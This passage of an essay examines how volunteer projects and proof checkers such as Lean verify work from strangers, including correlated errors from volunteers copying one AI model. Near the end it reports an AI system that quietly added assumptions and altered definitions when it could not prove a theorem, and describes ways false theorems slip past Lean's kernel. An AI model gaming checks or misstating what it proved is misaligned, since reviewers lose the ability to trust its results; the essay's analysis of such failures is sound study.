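0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942

If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. But if all five repeat the answer of the same AI model, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the organiser has collected one answer five times.

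The benefit can be lost even if only some of the five volunteers use the model. The table assumes that the others still answer independently.

| Volunteers who repeat the same model | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| None or one | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three or more | 80% |

With three, the model has a majority by itself, and the other two volunteers cannot change the result however good they are.

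Copying also removes disagreement as a warning sign of error. Five independent volunteers would split on about two-thirds of the questions, and when they all agreed, they would be wrong only about once in 1,000. Five people repeating one model's answers always agree and are wrong one time in five, so an organiser who sends only disputed items to an expert would never send any. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI reviewers that make the same mistakes.

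Voting also reduces accuracy when volunteers are usually wrong. If five independent volunteers are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Even without AI, real volunteers' answers are less independent than the formula assumes. Here is how Snapshot Serengeti's results compare with those expected from independent volunteers who are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

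| Volunteers per picture | If errors were independent | Snapshot Serengeti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | about 85% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | about 98% |

The real gap is probably wider, because wrong votes should scatter across the 48 options and make the right answer easier to pick out. Most of these volunteers never met, but they saw the same pictures, and a blurred animal at the edge of the frame misleads nearly everyone. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, accuracy was still low after 30 votes. Adding reviewers works well against careless mistakes, but it helps much less when most reviewers find the question hard.

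Better aggregation helps a little. Hines, Swanson and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregating User Input in Ecology Citizen Science Projects*, reached 98.6% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti with a different algorithm that needed fewer volunteers per photo. The plurality rule also ignored useful information about who was voting. According to Kosmala and colleagues, new volunteers averaged 78.5% accuracy, while most of those who had classified hundreds of pictures were above 90%.

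### Weighting volunteers by measured skill

The astronomy project Space Warps measured each volunteer's skill and used the measurements to get reliable data. Volunteers looked for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or galaxy clusters massive enough to bend light from objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are so rare that, in *Space Warps*, Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) expected only about 100 in the 430,000 images they put online, or roughly two in 10,000.

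The team mixed in images with known answers. Some were real images with a simulated lens added, and others were real images that experts had found to contain no lens. Volunteers knew about these tests but could not tell which images they were. After answering one, they immediately learned whether they were right. At first, two in five images were tests, and this fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience. The team never stopped the tests because it wanted volunteers to stay alert.

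From these answers, software kept two numbers for each volunteer: the share of simulated lenses they recognised and the share of empty images they correctly passed over. It then used Bayes' theorem to update the probability that a new image contained a lens each time someone judged it. This is easiest to follow in odds. When a volunteer reports a lens, the odds are multiplied by

(share of lenses recognised) / (1 − share of empty images passed over)

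If a volunteer recognises 80% of lenses and correctly rejects 90% of images without one, their report of a lens multiplies the odds that the image contains one by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The odds start at about 1 to 5,000, so one report raises the probability only to 0.16%. Four reports from equally good volunteers raise it to 45%, and five to 87%. If one of these volunteers reports no lens, the odds fall to about two-ninths of what they were.

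Someone who marks half of all images at random has no effect, because their factor is 0.5/0.5. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, because the software learns to treat their answers as evidence for the opposite. A new volunteer can therefore start without credentials on the first day and gain influence by getting the test images right.

However, the calculation treats each report as independent evidence. If all five volunteers had repeated the answers of one model with the same error rates, the software would still report 87%, though the evidence would justify only 0.16%. Measuring volunteers' skill on test images does not prevent this error, because all five would score well by repeating the model's answers.

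The team withdrew images once they became very unlikely to contain a lens, so volunteers spent their time on better candidates. In eight months, 37,000 people made 11 million judgments and cut the 430,000 images to 3,381. In the next stage, the site slowed down and the tests became harder, with false alarms from the first stage now serving as the empty images. Marshall and colleagues expected the resulting list to include over 90% of the lenses, and about 30% of its candidates to be real. According to *Space Warps II* (2015), the team then averaged grades for the remaining candidates and kept those above a threshold. The volunteers had raised the share of real lenses from two in 10,000 to about three in ten, and left few enough candidates for astronomers to examine.

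The 90% figure applies only to lenses like the ones in the tests, and the team had removed simulated lenses that were hard to spot. A later search, which began in 2018 and was reported in *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020), included some hard ones. In that search, 90% of the easy simulated lenses ended up with a probability above one half of being a lens, but only a third of the hard ones made the list of promising candidates. Volunteers also recognised 49 of 52 known real lenses, and the three they missed were all hard. A project that tests its reviewers on obvious errors will likewise overestimate how many subtle ones they catch.

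People can sometimes go beyond their training, though. Marshall and colleagues mention a red arc that volunteers found after seeing mainly blue and green examples. The project also had a discussion forum where volunteers could read others' opinions of an image before judging it. The team could not track who had done so, but it accepted the possible loss of strict independence because the discussions helped people learn what a good candidate looked like.

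### When an expert has to check everything

Two British projects asked the public to photograph bumblebees and identify the species. Blooms for Bees recruited mainly gardeners, while BeeWatch drew people particularly interested in bumblebees. One volunteer identified each bee, and an expert then checked the photo. *Evaluating the ability of citizen scientists to identify bumblebee (Bombus) species* (Falk, Foster and colleagues, 2019) compared the volunteers' identifications with the experts'.

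Gardeners correctly named 44% of the bees that experts could identify, and BeeWatch's volunteers named 49%, although both groups had identification guides. Among species with many records, accuracy was worst for the garden bumblebee, *Bombus hortorum*. Gardeners reported it 474 times, and the experts confirmed 23 of those reports, about 5%. Most of the others were two similar black-and-yellow species. The experts also found 47 garden bumblebees reported under other names, so volunteers had recognised only 23 of 70. A vote among them could easily have given the wrong answer.

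Because of these errors, the gardeners reported 23 species when the photos showed only 15. Anyone using the unchecked records would have overestimated the number of species by 53%.

Expert checking was slow on Blooms for Bees, where one expert got through about 35 records an hour while writing feedback to each volunteer. At that rate, the first year's 4,200 records would take 120 hours. BeeWatch had better photos and software that wrote the feedback, and its expert could check up to 240 records an hour. About 20% of Blooms for Bees records and 11% of BeeWatch records could not be identified from the photo. Some of those volunteers may have been right, but nobody could confirm it. Reviewers have a similar problem when a researcher publishes a result without the data or code.

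Volunteers improved with feedback. Gardeners named 24% of bees correctly on their first record and 44% from their tenth onwards, and for BeeWatch the figures were 31% and 55%. Some of the improvement may be because keener people stayed longer. Falk and colleagues also suspect that some volunteers were less careful because they could submit a name they were unsure of and let an expert correct it. AI-assisted newcomers can be tempted to rely on reviewers in the same way.

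BeeWatch's volunteers left the species blank on a third of their records, compared with 7% for the gardeners, which probably helps explain why more of the names they did give were right (59% against 40%). Snapshot Serengeti had removed the option to leave the species blank. A guess does little harm and may help when 26 other people will look at the same picture, but if only one person names the bee, the guess becomes the record until an expert corrects it. Most research submissions are closer to the bumblebee case, with one author making a claim and perhaps one reader checking it.

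### Agreement in public

iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photos of wild plants, animals and fungi, leaves the checking to its users. Anyone can suggest a name for anyone's photo. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain that a record usually becomes "Research Grade" when it has details such as a date and location and at least two identifications, with more than two-thirds of them agreeing on the species. An expert's identification counts the same as a beginner's. Research Grade records with suitable licences go to an international database that scientists use.

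The app can also suggest a name from the photo. In January 2026 its image-recognition model covered 112,613 species and other groups, according to the staff post *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026).

In 2024 iNaturalist's staff began to measure the accuracy of its records by asking experienced users to re-identify 1,000 of them, drawn at random. iNaturalist considered a user qualified for a species after three "improving identifications", in which the user was the first to suggest a name that others then accepted. About 890 of the 1,232 people it contacted took part, and each record got four opinions on average. *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* (2024) estimates that 95% of Research Grade observations were correct, 3% were uncertain, and 2% were wrong.

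In the second round, validators' three identifications also had to be from the same continent as the record. This time iNaturalist found 97% of Research Grade records correct, compared with 79% of those still awaiting confirmation. Not all of that gap is due to checking, since species that are easy to identify are more likely to be named correctly and also get a second opinion sooner.

A third round with 10,000 records gave 95% again, but the larger sample showed that accuracy was lower for some groups. iNaturalist (2024) estimated that only 81% of Research Grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a plausible range of 68% to 91%. By the fifth round, in December 2025, the overall figure had fallen to 91%, although only 1% of records were wrong. iNaturalist's staff explained that the other 8% were mostly records that no qualified person had reviewed in time. Across all the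 rounds, they estimated that 76% of records of rare North American insects were correct, based on just 74 records. Well-known species such as mallards and monarch butterflies raise the overall average, a pattern also seen in the Serengeti data.

The validators could see the earlier identifications and each other's. Staff told critics that this would not affect the results as long as validators were competent and followed the instructions, which told them to give a broader name, such as the family, if they were unsure of the species. One user added that museum experts also see a specimen's previous labels. But an unsure validator who sees four people agreeing may agree too, and this then counts as confirmation in the experiment. Validators contradicted one another on under 2% of records in each of the first two rounds. That could mean they were nearly always right, or that the same names on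 the screen influenced them.

An earlier experiment found less agreement. In iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017), experts' identifications matched or refined the existing name in 88% of 1,156 cases and conflicted with it in 8%. The methods were different, so the gap does not measure how much seeing the earlier names affects agreement.

iNaturalist has also considered giving more weight to users with a good record. A follow-up to the 2017 update raised the idea but worried that it would turn identification into a game, and that people would not understand why one record was Research Grade and another was not. Space Warps could weight its volunteers with less trouble because nobody owned the images. On iNaturalist, as on a research forum, the contributors care what happens to their own submissions.

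Errors can still be corrected after a record becomes Research Grade, because it stays open to new identifications. In *Accuracy Experiment*, a forum discussion of the 2026 round, users noticed that recent records were more often wrong or uncertain than old ones. One likely reason is that people have had longer to fix the old ones. But correcting records depends on having enough people with the skill to do it. One user who sorts difficult plants wrote that they were overwhelmed, because the backlog was growing while new specialists arrived slowly.

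### When volunteers accept an AI's suggestion

iNaturalist's image-recognition model makes it a good place to look for the effect of AI on volunteers' judgments. So far the evidence is mostly anecdotal. One validator in the third round received a bracket fungus whose only identification came from an inexperienced user, who had probably accepted the first suggestion. The photo did not show enough to name the species. But other users said that they knew the species perfectly well and clicked on the suggestion to save typing. Seeing that someone chose the AI's suggestion therefore does not reveal whether they checked it.

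AI suggestions may also have influenced who qualified as a validator. After the first round, a staff member acknowledged that someone could have made the three qualifying identifications by luck or by relying on suggestions. In the third round, a user reported being asked to validate a record from the genus *Diplotaxis* when their only experience with it was three observations of their own, for which they had accepted AI suggestions they could not really verify. If many validators qualified this way, iNaturalist would partly have been checking AI suggestions against answers that also came from the AI.

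The Research Grade rule needs only two people to agree, so it is vulnerable when both rely on the same AI suggestion. Suppose two people identify a photo independently, each is right 80% of the time, and they could confuse the species with only one other. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). If both instead accept the same suggestion from a model that is right 80% of the time, they always agree, and the record is right 80% of the time.

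The model's mistakes could also persist, because it learns from photos that users have identified. iNaturalist's staff already worry that wrongly labelled photos distort its training. The model includes a species only once that species has around 60 observations and 100 photos, so it cannot suggest the rarest species and may offer a common relative instead. Volunteers are also worst at identifying rare species, so they are least likely to notice these mistakes.

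Research Grade records are highly accurate, so the suggestions probably have not ruined the data, at least for common species. iNaturalist could measure their effect properly by giving two groups the same difficult photos and hiding the suggestions and earlier names from one group. A user proposed this after the first accuracy experiment, but none of the experiments up to the fifth used this design.

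### What these methods need

Each of these projects asked all its contributors the same question. Snapshot Serengeti could count votes because everyone chose from the same 48 options. If one reviewer of an alignment paper checks the proof, another the experiment and a third the novelty, a two-to-one vote in favour means little because they answered different questions. An editor could ask all three the same narrow question, such as whether the experiment included a particular control, but would then have to decide which questions matter.

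Someone also has to be able to establish the right answer for at least some of the items. Without the gold standard, Swanson and colleagues would not have known that the crowd was bad at identifying aardwolves, and Marshall and colleagues could not have told a skilled volunteer from a guesser. Some alignment tasks could meet this condition. For example, volunteers could label conversations in which researchers had instructed a model to lie, and the researchers would know the answers. But nobody has an answer key for how much we can learn about real AI systems from the off-switch game. A vote on that question would measure what reviewers believe, and weighting reviewers by skill would favour those who agree with whoever wrote the answers used to score them.

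Finally, the errors have to be reasonably independent. Organisers can help by hiding earlier answers and asking contributors whether they used AI and which model. These steps do not help with mistaken ideas that everyone in a field has learned, and alignment researchers probably share some because they read one another's work. Proofs largely avoid this problem, because one person who finds a gap can show it to everyone else, no matter how many had voted to accept the proof.

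## How did open mathematics projects accept work from strangers?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers began the Polymath projects in 2009. Anyone could contribute ideas about a project's research problem on a blog or wiki. Moderators did much of the reading needed to find gaps in a proof. They reviewed the contributions and combined the useful ones into an argument.

This limited how large a project could get, because every new participant gave the moderators more to read, and only people who already followed the argument could help them. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Equational Theories Project* that traditional collaborations avoid this difficulty by staying small. Their members, usually fewer than ten and mostly academics with similar training, talk the problem through and check one another's drafts, which fifty strangers in different time zones cannot do.

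The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, had more than fifty contributors and over 22 million statements to check. Its organisers verified the proofs with Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

### Twenty-two million questions

The project studied magmas. A magma is any set of objects with an operation, written ◇, that combines two of them to give an object in the same set. Whole numbers with addition are an example. An equational law is an equation that holds whatever objects we substitute for its letters, such as these two:

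- the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x
- the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, which means that every pair gives the same result

One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. The constant law implies the commutative law, because if all results are the same, then x ◇ y equals y ◇ x. The reverse is false, because addition is commutative but 1 + 2 does not equal 3 + 4. One counterexample refutes an implication, but a proof has to cover every magma, including infinite ones.

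There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Asking whether each one implies each of the others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. A computer can answer most of them easily. A search through small magmas found 524 that together refute 13.6 million implications, over 96% of the false ones. Many other answers follow from known ones, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The project needed Lean proofs of only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and other software derived the rest.

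About two dozen refutations needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. By 14 April 2025 the project had settled all 22 million questions.

The accuracy that satisfied the Serengeti ecologists would not have been enough here. Some contributors trained a small neural network on part of the data, and it predicted the remaining answers with 99.7% accuracy. At that rate, the whole project would have about 66,000 wrong answers, and each could lead to more. If contributors wrongly recorded that law A implies law B, they would also conclude that every law implying A implies every law that follows from B.

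### From a claim to a merged proof

Some contributors had no graduate training in mathematics, and some were mathematicians who had never used a proof checker. They could take part because the questions required only general familiarity with abstract algebra, and because anyone could work on a few implications without understanding the rest of the project.

A contribution went through these steps:

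1. An organiser posted a task on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, often after a discussion in the project's chat forum.
2. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it. Software allowed only one claim at a time, so two people would not do the same work.
3. The contributor wrote the proof and submitted it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code.
4. Software checked that the whole project still compiled and ran further tests on the proofs, and people reviewed the code.
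5. If there were no problems, the proof was merged into the project.

In an earlier project, Tao had kept track of claims by hand. Automating this gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work. Other large projects have since adopted the system, including one to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

One person might find the argument for a result, another write it out in detail and a third translate it into Lean. If a result had only an ordinary written proof, contributors could label it a conjecture until someone translated the proof. This was sensible because many of the written proofs contained significant errors. Labelling results this way also let people who could not write Lean contribute sound ideas.

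LLMs helped little with the difficult questions at the time, and conventional theorem-proving software helped much more. But ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules that settled every question about what one of the laws implies. The contributors could use the guess safely because they could verify it formally.

### What Lean checks

People usually write Lean proofs with high-level commands, such as an instruction to simplify an expression. Lean expands these into individual logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the permitted axioms and theorems it has already checked. If a command has a bug and produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof. Reviewers therefore do not need to judge whether the author is competent or even understands the proof.

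This also makes bad submissions easy to turn away. Rute (2025), who works on AI for theorem proving, notes that many Lean proofs from cranks and AI do not even compile. Reviewers can return those without reading them.

There are still ways to get a false theorem past the kernel, and the project guarded against several of them. A contributor can declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so the project allowed only a small set of trusted axioms. It also banned native_decide, which runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the result. This is fast, but the kernel does not check the calculation, so a bug in the compiler could let a false theorem through.

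Lean can also let code store a theorem that the kernel has not checked, so the project used lean4checker to run the stored proofs through the kernel again. A second tool, lean4lean, is a separately written version of the kernel that helps catch bugs in the original. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), work on proving parts of the kernel correct had already uncovered a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a false theorem.

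AI has since helped people find more of these bugs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days after Lean's developers fixed it, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a different bug. Someone reported that bug three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

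A second checker does not always help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that an independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but it had a bug of its own, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In another case the reference describes, both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof, although lean4lean probably would not have. Proof checkers can have correlated errors too, even when different people write them.

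An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs, but an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed with deliberately misleading ones. For both, it recommends comparator, a tool released in June 2026 that can check a proof with several kernels. Comparator also builds the proof in an isolated environment, because compiling someone's Lean code can run other programs on the reviewer's computer. Even with these bugs, Lean is far more reliable than human reviewers at checking whether a proof's steps are valid.

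### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean checks the theorem someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is properly written.

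People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can pass every check. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which a single line of code makes the plus sign mean multiplication in Lean, so that it is easy to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof passed Lean's standard checks, including lean4checker. Contradictory assumptions are equally dangerous, because anything can be proved from them.

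Comparator catches the plus-sign trick by comparing the submission with a separate file in which a trusted person has stated the theorem. That person still has to state it correctly and check that every definition it uses is right. Bolan and colleagues point out that only human review can catch a mistake there. Similar misreadings have affected AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

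Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader could easily assume so when a paper comes with Lean code.

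The Equational Theories Project had less trouble with this because its statements were short equations from a single numbered list. Other fields need far more definitions. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

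Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that was too broad, which could make the list longer than it should be and the theorem easier to prove.

AI systems may also change a statement when they cannot prove it. In early 2026 the computer scientist Shreyas Srinivas asked one to write a Lean proof of a well-known theorem about distributed computing. It added very strong assumptions to the intermediate results. When Srinivas objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Today's models are much better at proving theorems, but a reviewer who knows what the theorem should say still has to check for such changes.

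### Why Mathlib reviews proofs that already work

Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the Equational Theories Project relied on it. It has nearly 300,000 theorems, 2.5 million lines of code and over 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean checks every proof, but people also have to review every contribution before it goes in.

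Experienced users review contributions to Mathlib because a correct proof can still be of little use to anyone else. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, explain that there are usually several ways to set up a definition, and some make later work much easier than others. A theorem may also be too narrow, or in a place where nobody will find it. A proof may work today but break when someone improves another part of the library. Review also teaches newcomers to avoid these problems. They can propose changes without worrying that they will break something, since Lean checks the proofs and an experienced user looks at the rest.

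Programs called linters do much of the routine checking. Some enforce rules about layout and documentation. Others warn about commands that are likely to break after an update, or find assumptions that a proof never uses, which may mean the theorem is true more generally. Contributors get this feedback immediately, and reviewers can concentrate on design.

Anyone, including a newcomer, may review a contribution, and people who give useful reviews can become official reviewers. An official reviewer's approval alerts the maintainers, a group of about 30 who make the final decision. In the year before Baanen and colleagues wrote, official reviewers approved about a third of the accepted contributions before the maintainers decided on them.

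The backlog is still large. In 2025 there were about 1,500 open pull requests, or 50 for each maintainer. *Accelerating mathematics*, an undated essay, gives a figure of over 2,000. Some of these need changes from the author or depend on another contribution, so the maintainers built a dashboard to identify the ones waiting for a reviewer. GitHub shows when a pull request last changed, but a passing comment resets that date, so the dashboard adds up the time each one has spent waiting for review. Software also suggests reviewers based on their expertise and capacity, and a triage team looks for forgotten contributions. Persistent delays in one area show the maintainers where to recruit.

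AI-written proofs tested this standard. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a Lean proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, which another team was already working on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that that team tried to clean up the AI's code for reuse but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. About a week after announcing its eight-dimensional proof, Math, Inc. announced a proof of about 500,000 lines for the 24-dimensional case. Later pruning removed more than half of those lines.

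Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to a 96-core machine. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so Avigad and colleagues think the code probably has little lasting value, and they consider a poor formal version of a known result worse than none.

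That judgment depends on what the proof is for. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof mattered for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes using Lean and AI to check new research papers. This code can be ugly, as long as it states the right theorem and compiles. A venue that only wants to know whether a newcomer's theorem is true does not need Mathlib's standards, but anyone who wants to build on the proof probably does.

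### Tau Ceti leaves the code to AI

In February 2026, in a discussion titled *sloplib*, Buzzard asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI wrote a library to a lower standard than Mathlib's. The proofs might be ten times too long, but AI could cover subjects that Mathlib was too slow to reach. Some users worried about computing costs, or that people would stop contributing to Mathlib once a rough version of a result existed. Buzzard thought people could check the important definitions fairly quickly, but another user reported spending a lot of effort on any definition that AI had helped to write.

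Tau Ceti, a library launched in July 2026 with support from organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, is trying something similar. People write roadmaps that set out which mathematics to add and how. AI systems write all the code, and other AI systems review it against criteria that people have written. The main jobs in the three projects compare as follows.

| | Equational Theories Project | Mathlib | Tau Ceti |
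|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the goals | Organisers | Contributors and maintainers | Human roadmap authors |
| Writes the proofs | Volunteers and theorem-proving software | Mostly volunteers | AI |
| Checks the proofs | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Checks statements and definitions | Maintainers | Reviewers and maintainers | AI, using human criteria |
| Judges whether the code is reusable | Maintainers | Reviewers and maintainers | AI, using human criteria |

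The AI reviewers' criteria cover misstated theorems, theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never be met, and proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere. They also cover duplication, generality, naming and documentation. The reviewers can approve a contribution, request changes or block it. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines, which also keeps it short enough for someone to read.

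Tau Ceti also has a sensible way to stop its backlog from growing. Contributors usually run a program that picks a task for their AI, and it puts reviewing and repairing existing contributions ahead of new work. The project discourages people from skipping these chores. As more people join, review capacity grows along with the number of submissions, which did not happen in Polymath. But contributors have to pay for the AI that writes their code. The project's organisers acknowledge that this could keep some people out and have no solution yet.

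Tau Ceti has grown quickly. By November 2026, the file that states Axiom's classification theorem drew on over 250,000 lines of its code. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that use the library. This is some evidence that the code is reusable, though several of the packages come from Lean's own developers and two are versions of the same package.

It is much less clear how well the AI reviewers work. Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of their reviews and has a prototype system in which people and AI compare reviews. But the project's description gives no error rates, and contributors run the reviews by hand because the system that would start them automatically is switched off. An AI reviewer may also miss a bad definition for the same reason that an AI author wrote it. The organisers expect confidence to come mainly from use, because people who try to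 prove further theorems with a faulty definition are likely to run into trouble. That will take time, and it will not help with definitions that nobody uses.

### What organisers still had to do

The Equational Theories Project used formal verification, so it could accept a proof without relying on the contributor's reputation. A stranger could prove a hard implication on their first day and have it count as much as one from Tao. arXiv's endorsement rule and LessWrong's exemptions for authors the moderators know rely on reputation because those venues have no comparable way to check the work itself.

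The organisers still had to review definitions, look for banned commands and check the software around Lean, including the programs that extended the proved results to all 22 million questions. Lean does not verify those programs, and an indexing error in one could have led contributors to pursue false conjectures. Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers' role to that of the senior scientists on a large experiment, who need to understand the whole project and spend most of their time managing it.

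The Equational Theories Project started with too few maintainers, and some early design decisions were hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had the concept. By then, replacing their version would have taken too much work. Lean did not flag the duplicate because every proof in it was valid. Bolan and colleagues recommend having a team of maintainers in place before inviting the public.

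The organisers' most important decision may have been to choose a problem that they could divide into millions of precise questions, with easy ones for newcomers and a clear point at which the work was finished. Few research problems, in mathematics or elsewhere, have these features. In alignment research, for example, Lean could check the algebra of the off-switch game, but not whether the game is relevant to real AI systems.

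## What did AI solutions to the Erdős problems reveal about checking?

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, sometimes offering cash for an answer. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, put a collection of them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them open.

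Like the Equational Theories Project, Bloom's list gives strangers specific questions to work on. But Erdős wrote in ordinary mathematical prose and was sometimes ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each question (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). The label "open" is also loose, roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

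In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where amateurs and professionals began working together. That November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and once nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw, but accepted the proof after the two of them debated it. Van Doorn could answer the objection because he understood his own argument, whereas someone who has copied a proof from a chatbot may not be able to.

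### Newcomers with chatbots

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions that were already in the literature, which was useful because Bloom's list was out of date on all ten.

The list then attracted much more attention. In December, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college after studying some mathematics, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. They found it did better if they made a problem sound easier than it was. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which he believed was the first new solution an LLM had found entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted he had made this kind of mistake twice and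 asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from Harmonic, to certify the proof's logic, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Barreto, who is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

Price's solution to problem 1196 was more significant. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify what chatbots give him. He asks one for a solution, asks a fresh copy to check it, and repeats until he has something that looks workable. Copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, so he also needs people to check the results. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who were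 able and willing to do this. In May 2026 Price and Barreto published the solution to 1196 in a paper with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others.

The mathematicians put their names on the paper, which is a stronger commitment than an anonymous review. The process was also fair to Price, who had no credentials. But it relied on Barreto to connect him with experts, and most newcomers do not have a friend who can do that. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who cannot verify AI's output now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and Bloom expects that nobody will ever read them.

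### DeepMind's 700 problems

People usually announce their successes but not their failures, so we cannot use stories like these to estimate how often AI solutions are wrong. Google DeepMind published its failures too. From 2 to 9 December 2025, it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's AI checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language without using Lean, passed 212 answers as possibly correct.

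A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, checked those 212 answers. They worked quickly, accepting that they would make some mistakes, and left 27 answers for specialists to examine closely. When a solution was correct but might not be new, the specialists consulted outside experts. The team could not judge 12 answers right or wrong, for example because the question was open-ended. Feng and colleagues report these results for the other 200.

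| Result | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 13 solutions, Aletheia had found five in the literature and rediscovered three that were already published. Only five seemed to be new, and three of those settled just part of a problem. The experts thought that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of graduate exercises.

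The AI checker still spared the mathematicians from grading 488 of the 700 answers. If it rejected no correct answers, it raised the share that were technically correct from 9% to about 30%. But the team could not have graded all 700, so we do not know how often it rejected correct answers.

The 68.5% error rate is for one system in late 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. But better mathematics alone would not have prevented the drop from 63 to 13, because the 50 excluded proofs were already valid.

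### Correct answers to the wrong question

Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős meant to ask. They had expected the hard part to be checking the proofs.

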